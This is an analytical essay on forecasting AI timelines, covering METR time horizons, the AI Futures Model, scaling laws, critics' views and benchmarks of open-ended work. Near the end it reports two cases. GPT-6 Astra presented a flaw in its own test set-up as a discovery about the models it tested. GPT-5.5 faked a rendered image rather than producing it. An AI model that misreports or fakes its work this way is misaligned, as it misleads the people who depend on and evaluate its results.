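Such a gap can arise when only one part of the work gets faster. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast and every other part of making software took as long as before. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time. Even if coding then became instant, releases would be only 56% above their old level, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it.

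This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that doing one task faster may not speed up the whole process much. It doesn't show that the gap will last, because the 56% ceiling disappears if AI also learns to do the deciding and testing. Counting releases also misses improvements in their quality, as well as software that companies write only for their own use. Downloads responded weakly, and they are harder for AI to raise because people have only so much time for new software.

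Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), after another eighteen months of rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close it is to automating AI research. Their tone differs considerably from that of the original essay, which called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than its abilities do.

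The "missing quadrant" comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both seriously. They put many heads of AI companies in the group that expects superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, citing Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who discusses slow experiments and human institutions as limits on powerful AI but expects very fast progress despite them. His disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is about how much those limits will slow progress.

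Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They argue that if AI makes drugs easier to discover and clinical trials become the main source of delay, regulators could look for faster ways to test drugs, including computer simulation. This weakens the comparison with electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor did much to popularize. How quickly AI spreads would depend partly on political decisions that nobody has made yet, and a forecaster who expects delays like those of the past is assuming that governments will not choose to shorten them.

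## How one trend yields different dates

Some forecasters extend a trend in AI itself instead of choosing among historical cases. They most often use the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Two people can accept every point on METR's chart and still give dates years apart, because they must also decide where the trend stands today, how fast the time horizon will grow, and how long it would need to be for AI to reach the milestone they care about.

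### How METR measures the time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so one attempt of an hour and another of four hours give a length of two hours. Because these people are new to the project, METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee, rather than by someone who already knows the code.

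Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. In its simplest form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *s* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

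METR's original estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. Those two points make *s* about 0.8. The curve then implies that GPT-5 would succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that every attempt has an even chance.

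METR calculates error bars by repeating its calculation on many random samples of its tasks and runs. The bars are widest for the best models because they fail few of the tasks. In early 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

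### Version 1.1 and the doubling time

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the rest. It also switched to different testing software, which had little effect on the results.

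The new tasks changed the estimates for some models considerably. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Two versions of GPT-4, from 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. Lower values at the start of a trend and higher ones at the end make it steeper, so the doubling time got shorter:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
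|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the version 1.1 trend since 2019 uses their old values.)

The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of version does. Someone who treats the whole period as one steady trend gets between six and seven months, which METR rounds to seven. Someone who thinks progress sped up in 2024 gets about three months. The recent data are more relevant if the speed-up lasts, but they include few models.

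Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for these errors. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

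In November 2026 METR updated the measure again. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include some that take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

### From a trend to a date

Suppose that the best model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, and that a forecaster thinks AI could take over some kind of work once it can complete tasks that take a person a year. A work-year is about 2,000 hours. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is:

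months = doubling time in months × log₂(horizon required ÷ starting horizon)

The required time horizon is 645 times the starting one, which takes 9.3 doublings. The table also shows the result for a forecaster who requires three work-years:

| Horizon required at 80% | Doublings | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |
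| Three work-years | 10.9 | 44 months (January 2030) | 76 months (September 2032) |

The same measurement gives dates from mid-2029 to late 2032. Most of the spread comes from the choice of doubling time, which moves the date by more than two years. Tripling the required task length adds only six months at the faster pace and 11 months at the slower one. With the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024, AI would reach a task length of one work-year in August 2028.

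The starting value can matter just as much. Claude Opus 4.6's interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or 15 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one. Estimates based on real work differ even more. Naam calculates that extending METR's chart with a broader benchmark index gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's records of its own research. With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach a time horizon of one work-year in October 2028 starting from the higher value and in February 2031 starting from the lower one. Someone who thinks METR's tasks are much easier than real work can therefore accept its doubling time and still expect a much later date.

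### If each doubling is faster than the last

These calculations assume that every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters instead expect a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *r*, then *n* doublings take:

months = *d* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*) ÷ *r*

As *n* grows, this approaches *d* ÷ *r*, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The next table starts from the same 3 hours 6 minutes, and the first doubling takes four months. Its first row shows a trend that slows down.

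| Change in length of each doubling | One work-year | Three work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 57 months | 73 months | Never |
| None | 37 months | 44 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 30 months | 34 months | 80 months |
| 10% shorter | 25 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| 15% shorter | 21 months | 22 months | 27 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches an infinite time horizon four months before the steady trend reaches three work-years. The required horizon also matters much less, because the last few doublings take hardly any time. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI needs a horizon of one work-year or three would differ by only two months.

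A model has an infinite time horizon if its success rate stays above the chosen level however long the task is. Cotra gives a reason AI could approach this. A one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a company can split a year-long software project into pieces. If most long projects consist of shorter tasks, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might handle projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take a person two months.

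A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a similar argument from the slope of METR's curve. As an illustration with invented numbers and a straight line in place of the curve, suppose a model completes 90% of one-minute tasks and loses ten percentage points each time the tasks get ten times longer. Its success rate falls to 50% at 10,000 minutes, or about a week. If it loses only five points each time, it reaches 50% at 100 million minutes, or 190 years. Slopes have been getting flatter, and if that continued, the time horizon could explode. But the commenter cautions that the measured slopes are noisy, and that the trend across all companies became statistically significant only when METR added Claude Opus 4.5. The commenter thinks it would be safer to extrapolate from the time horizons themselves.

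The main objection to assuming acceleration is that the data don't clearly show it. In March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fit the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The doubling time has been shorter since 2024, but progress may have sped up only once. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the compute companies buy.

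Part of the speed-up may also come from how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons rose through most of this two-to-30-minute range between the release of GPT-4 in 2023 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, in early 2025.

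That can't explain the growth since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the time horizon rose from about one hour to 12, doubling about every 3.3 months. If Opus 4.6's time horizon was instead 5.3 hours, the low end of its interval, it doubled every five months. Growth was fast either way, but we can't tell from two points whether it was still speeding up.

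A forecaster can also assume too much acceleration. After GPT-5's release in 2025, a reader replying to tdo pointed out that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, so matching the line would have taken a nearly tenfold increase within months.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its AI Futures Model at the end of 2025 to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder would need, then projected when a company would have that much. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation, so a method that gets the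 same result with half the computation doubles effective compute.

The group has revised its forecasts several times. The dates below are medians and assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | First version |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling; Kokotajlo also required a shorter time horizon |
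| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods and a revised model |

In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for moving their dates. They had switched to version 1.1 of METR's measure and included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Finally, Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% time horizon he required for the Automated Coder from three years to one.

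The simple formula roughly shows how much each change moved Kokotajlo's date. From a starting value of 3 hours 6 minutes, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves the date for reaching three work-years 16 months earlier. Reducing the requirement to one work-year moves it another six months earlier. The actual change was about a year and a half rather than 22 months, because the full model is more complicated and began from different data. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount without the lower requirement, which also suggests that the faster doubling mattered most.

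No single parameter explains the smaller changes in August. Lifland and colleagues had become dissatisfied with time horizons because they didn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite value would be enough, and because people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, and each forecaster chose how to weight the three methods.

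They prefer the method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. In their simplest version, Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

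| Assumption | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift now makes little difference to the forecast date, which is an advantage over using time horizons. But the starting value is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these figures. The doubling time also relies on staff surveys, and if employees exaggerate more as AI becomes more popular, uplift will seem to grow faster than it does.

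METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, shows how researchers might get better data. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This compares two models on a single task, but the AI Futures Project needs to know how much faster people are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, and uplift minus 1 would have more than tripled. If Opus 4.6 had already made them three times as fast, uplift minus 1 would have only slightly more than doubled.

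The other new method uses the revenue of AI companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that this growth had continued into the $10 billion range. At that rate, doubling the revenue required for the Automated Coder would delay its predicted arrival by less than four months. Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt AI. A company could earn far more by selling the same coding tool to more people.

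All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced the dates, because the same people chose the estimates and all three methods use the same model of how effective compute will grow.

Even with a shared model, the forecasters differed widely in how uncertain they were about when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August, their 10th percentile dates were within five months of each other, but their 90th percentile dates were up to 40 years apart. Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

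### Biological anchors

When Cotra built a forecasting model in 2020, METR's trend did not exist. Cotra instead used the human brain as an anchor for how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. In outline, the main calculation multiplied three quantities:

training compute = compute per second of experience × number of training examples × seconds per example

Some forecasters base their estimates of training compute on the brain's computing power. If one thinks the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations a second and another thinks 10¹⁶, their estimates differ by at least a factor of 100.

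The length of the examples could matter even more. A model learning to predict the next moment gets feedback almost at once, while a model learning to run a company might wait months. Cotra thought in 2020 that training would probably need examples of medium or long duration. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written discussion with Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo argued that training could rely mostly on short examples, and suggested 100 trillion of them plus 100 million lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If the short ones last a second, each group adds up to 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so including the long ones only doubles the total. If all 100 trillion examples lasted 100,000 seconds (a little over a day), training would need 50,000 times as much compute as Kokotajlo's mixture.

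Such differences can become decades because compute may grow more slowly once companies can't simply buy more chips and must wait for chipmakers to expand. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year for five years and then double every two years:

| Compute required, compared with today | Wait |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 8 years |
| 1 million times | 22 years |
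| 100 million times | 35 years |

Each requirement is 100 times the one above it, but the wait grows by five years at the first step and by about 13 at each later one. In 2023 Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before the period of easy growth ended, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive afterwards. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of existing fully remote jobs was four years, and Cotra's was 13.

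Cotra's own median date for transformative AI had by then moved from about 2050 in the 2020 report to about 2040 in a 2022 update. In the 2023 discussion, Cotra said the biggest reason was that language models trained on short examples, with some further tinkering, had come to look like the default path to transformative AI instead of one of several. Cotra had also begun to ask how many more improvements the size of the step between one GPT model and the next it would take, an approach that relies much less on comparisons with the brain. In November 2026, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the recent acceleration compounded.

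Erdil's median in the 2023 discussion was 40 years, mostly because he doubted the whole approach. He would have agreed with Cotra about remote jobs if the compute-based models were basically right, but he gave only a 50% chance that they captured most of what mattered. If they were wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for unexpected problems. Kokotajlo replied that projects often overrun their plans, but that this is no reason to expect a measured trend to slow down, because past delays are already in the data. For example, people don't halve the historical growth rate of computer chips when they extend it. This is a good defence of extending METR's trend for a few more doublings, but it doesn't help to choose the time horizon at which AI could replace a programmer, which no past data can supply.

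## Whether current methods are enough

Anyone who extends a trend into the 2030s assumes that the methods behind it will keep working. Developers now train models on text, reward them for good answers and run them as agents with tools. People disagree about whether these methods can produce AGI because they disagree about whether more compute and training will keep improving the models, and whether those improvements will lead to general ability or only to excellence at certain kinds of task.

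Someone can expect models to keep improving and still doubt that this will lead to AGI. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that models will keep improving for ten years. If that happens, one thinks AGI is 80% likely and the other thinks 30%. They therefore put the overall chance of AGI from current methods at 72% and 27%.

### The case for scaling

The argument that current methods are enough has four premises:

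1. Models get predictably better at predicting text as developers add compute and data.
2. Better prediction brings a wide range of abilities, which further training turns into useful skills.
3. Developers can keep adding compute for several more years.
4. The remaining distance to human ability is short enough for those additions to cover.

The evidence for predictable improvement comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated this one:

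prediction error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. No model can get below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so ten times as many of both takes 100 times the compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Error | Error above the minimum |
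|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable error. Later researchers estimated somewhat different numbers but found the same pattern. The absolute gains look tiny. Reducing the error from 1.94 to 1.75 is like going from choosing among about seven equally likely tokens each time to choosing among slightly fewer than six.

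Small gains in prediction can still reflect large gains in ability. Learning to do algebra may improve predictions of only the few tokens that give the answers, which hardly changes the average error. The formula doesn't predict which abilities appear at which error, so people who make this argument rely on how much earlier models improved with scale. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. That is about the same increase as from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4, which passed professional exams.

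So far the answer to the first question has been yes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. That score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But compute can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which companies could build by about 2030, is close to the most the US economy could sustain. Developers may also run out of human-written text.

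The premise about the remaining distance is the weakest, because nobody knows what score on such an index would correspond to AGI or whether the index measures everything AGI would need.

### LeCun on world models

LeCun accepts that language models are useful and will improve, but he thinks they learn from the wrong material. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system built around a world model, a component that predicts the results of possible actions so that the system can compare plans before it acts. The world model would learn largely from video and predict only the important features of a scene. A driver, for example, needs to predict whether the car ahead will brake but not how each roadside leaf will move.

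LeCun supported this in 2024 by comparing how much data a child and a language model receive. If a child's eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁵ bytes. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens of two bytes each has received 2 × 10¹³, more than 50 times less. The comparison shows that text is a small part of human experience, but not that the rest is necessary for intelligence. Most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people blind from birth still learn to reason.

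AAAI (2025), the report of a panel convened by the main scientific society for AI, makes a similar case in its chapter on robots and other AI with a body. It argues that text leaves out the common sense that writers assume their readers share, and that a system that only watches can't test its ideas about cause and effect. But it adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes. Today's agents do more than watch. A coding agent that changes a line, runs the program and sees it fail has done an experiment, though only inside a computer.

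LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate, since a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, then:

chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. But if a model notices and repairs 99% of such errors, *e* falls to 0.001% and the 10,000-token answer has a 90% chance. Models now check their own reasoning and test their own code, so this argument is much weaker than it was for the chatbots of 2023, though it still applies to work in which nothing reveals the error.

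In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would develop world models, so his doubts are about language models, not AI in general.

### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks handle cases similar to their training data well and unfamiliar ones unreliably. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a small network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it answers 1110. A person would have learned to copy every digit, but the network has learned that the last digit is always 0. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks.

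His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that larger networks would not solve this. Models have kept improving since then, so the title was wrong if read as a forecast that they would stop. The claim that they would remain unreliable has held up better, although the errors have changed. Mollick finds that the weaknesses of Fable 5.2 are no longer simple mistakes or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

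In 2025 Marcus pointed to an experiment by researchers at Apple with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Reasoning models solved it with a few discs but failed completely with more, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Part of the problem is the length of the solution, which is 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* discs, or 32,767 moves for 15 discs, although the models failed on puzzles that need far fewer moves. A model that can run code avoids this problem by writing a short program that produces every move.

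In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argues that models improved because developers combined them with symbolic tools such as code interpreters, which he thinks supports his view that language models alone are not enough. By that standard, an agent that writes programs and checks proofs by computer is already the kind of hybrid he recommended. If such an agent became AGI, Marcus could still say that language models alone had not been enough, and an optimist could say that the methods of 2026 had been enough.

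### Chollet on learning new skills

François Chollet, another AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Two people may play a game equally well, but if one practised for ten hours and the other for ten thousand, the first learns far more efficiently. Developers can likewise get a high benchmark score by training a model on enough similar problems, and the score then shows little about how the model would handle something new.

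Chollet's ARC test measures this with puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Language models did badly for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% in December 2024, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks but denied that it was AGI. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

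The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. MindStudio, a software company, notes that OpenAI used an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, which the older models on OpenAI's chart did not have. The test's organizers called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. That fits Chollet's criterion, which requires people to run out of new tests that AI fails, not just AI to pass one. But each new test that AI passes makes it less likely that many such tests remain.

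Results from other games are mixed. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it. They did much better at *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy video game released in 2026 that they knew less about than its predecessor. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the highest difficulty, far below the figure of about 95% for top human players. The models evidently have some ability to handle new situations.

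### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite AAAI's survey, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question covered all current AI approaches, not just language models. The answers are also hard to convert into a forecast, since one person may call a 40% chance "unlikely" and another may reserve the word for 10%.

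"Scaling up" is ambiguous as well. It could mean making the same systems larger, or carrying on as AI companies do now, with new training methods every year. A researcher who expects AGI by 2035 from language models plus one new idea, such as lasting memory, might well answer "very unlikely". So the 76% isn't evidence that researchers expect AGI to come late.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to a summary on LessWrong by Teun van der Weij. Respondents chose which themes to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents about 112 of 147 people, and those who chose to answer may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

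The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. OpenAI released its first model trained heavily by reinforcement learning to reason in September 2024. The panel knew about such models and still thought AI lacked long-term planning, continual learning and a human-like memory for events. But respondents can't have seen agents like those of late 2026, which work for many hours, use other software and correct their own mistakes.

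These agents are still neural networks that developers train on text and then reward, so one could describe them as the approaches of 2024 with much more compute. Their progress would then be evidence against the majority. But one could also call reinforcement learning on this scale a new approach, in which case their progress would support those who thought that something more was needed. Planning has improved a great deal since the survey, while learning on the job remains a clear weakness. The survey is good evidence of what this group, mostly academics, believed in early 2025, but weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

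### Results on checkable problems

A task is checkable if a computer can tell whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning is very effective on checkable tasks because a program can grade millions of attempts without human review.

The most striking results are in mathematics. Besides solving the Millennium Prize problem, OpenAI's models produced a computer-checked Yang–Mills proof, in the mathematics that underlies particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written version is 1,147 pages long. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

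These results rule out the idea that language models can only repeat what is in their training data. They also show that a model can do original work in one field and still perform unevenly across fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, three points below Claude Fable 5.1.

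### Results on open-ended work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that clients have paid people to do. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train models on them. They left out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do every freelancer's job.

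| Agent | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Part of the increase comes from better ways of running the models. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agents had up to 24 hours per project and could use more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use.

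On METR's software tasks, models did worse on tasks that take people longer, but this pattern did not hold for these projects. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The time a project takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

Epoch AI tests models on a much smaller set of tasks from its own office. In October 2026 the set had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

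Hong reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and neither met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Astra and Fable, the two leading models, roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index despite the 17-point difference between them here, so models with similar benchmark averages can perform very differently on other tasks.

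Hong and colleagues describe a failure from October that illustrates the problem with judgement. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented this as a major discovery about those models rather than a flaw in its own set-up. But the test also misses some progress, because Epoch removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

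Another test gives models multi-week office projects built from thousands of emails, messages and transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

### How each side explains the gap

Optimists expect AI to automate open-ended work too, only later than checkable work. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, so the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) doubled about every two and a half months. At that pace, the rate would reach 90% in the late summer of 2027 and 99% in the spring of 2028. This extrapolation is naive, since agents also got larger budgets and the hardest projects may be unlike anything models do now. But a method that could not do open-ended work at all would not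 have produced such a rise.

Sceptics see the same difference as evidence that current methods depend on an automatic source of correct answers, since AI excels at tasks a program can mark but struggles with those only a person can judge. On this view, the rise on the Remote Labor Index may come from more training on similar work, which Chollet would regard as added skill rather than greater general ability.

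An experiment by the Center for AI Safety shows why this problem could last. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge passed were below standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its 3D model. A judge that can't use the design software properly would miss this. A developer who used such a judge in training would often reward work that only looks good.

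The same experiment also gives optimists some hope, because the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. Reinforcement learning can work with comparisons, so a judge that can reliably pick the better of two attempts might suffice, even if it can't determine whether either is good enough. Ranking several attempts by the same model is harder than ranking whole models, but developers can also pay people to judge.

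Both explanations fit the 2026 results, but they lead to different expectations. If developers keep increasing compute and training for two more years and the best models remain near 50% on the Remote Labor Index, that would count strongly against the optimists, because it would suggest that improvement had stalled on tasks where checking is hard. It would also count strongly against them if models mastered each set of tasks after developers trained them on similar ones but started near zero on every new set, because that would suggest that improvement was not leading to general ability.

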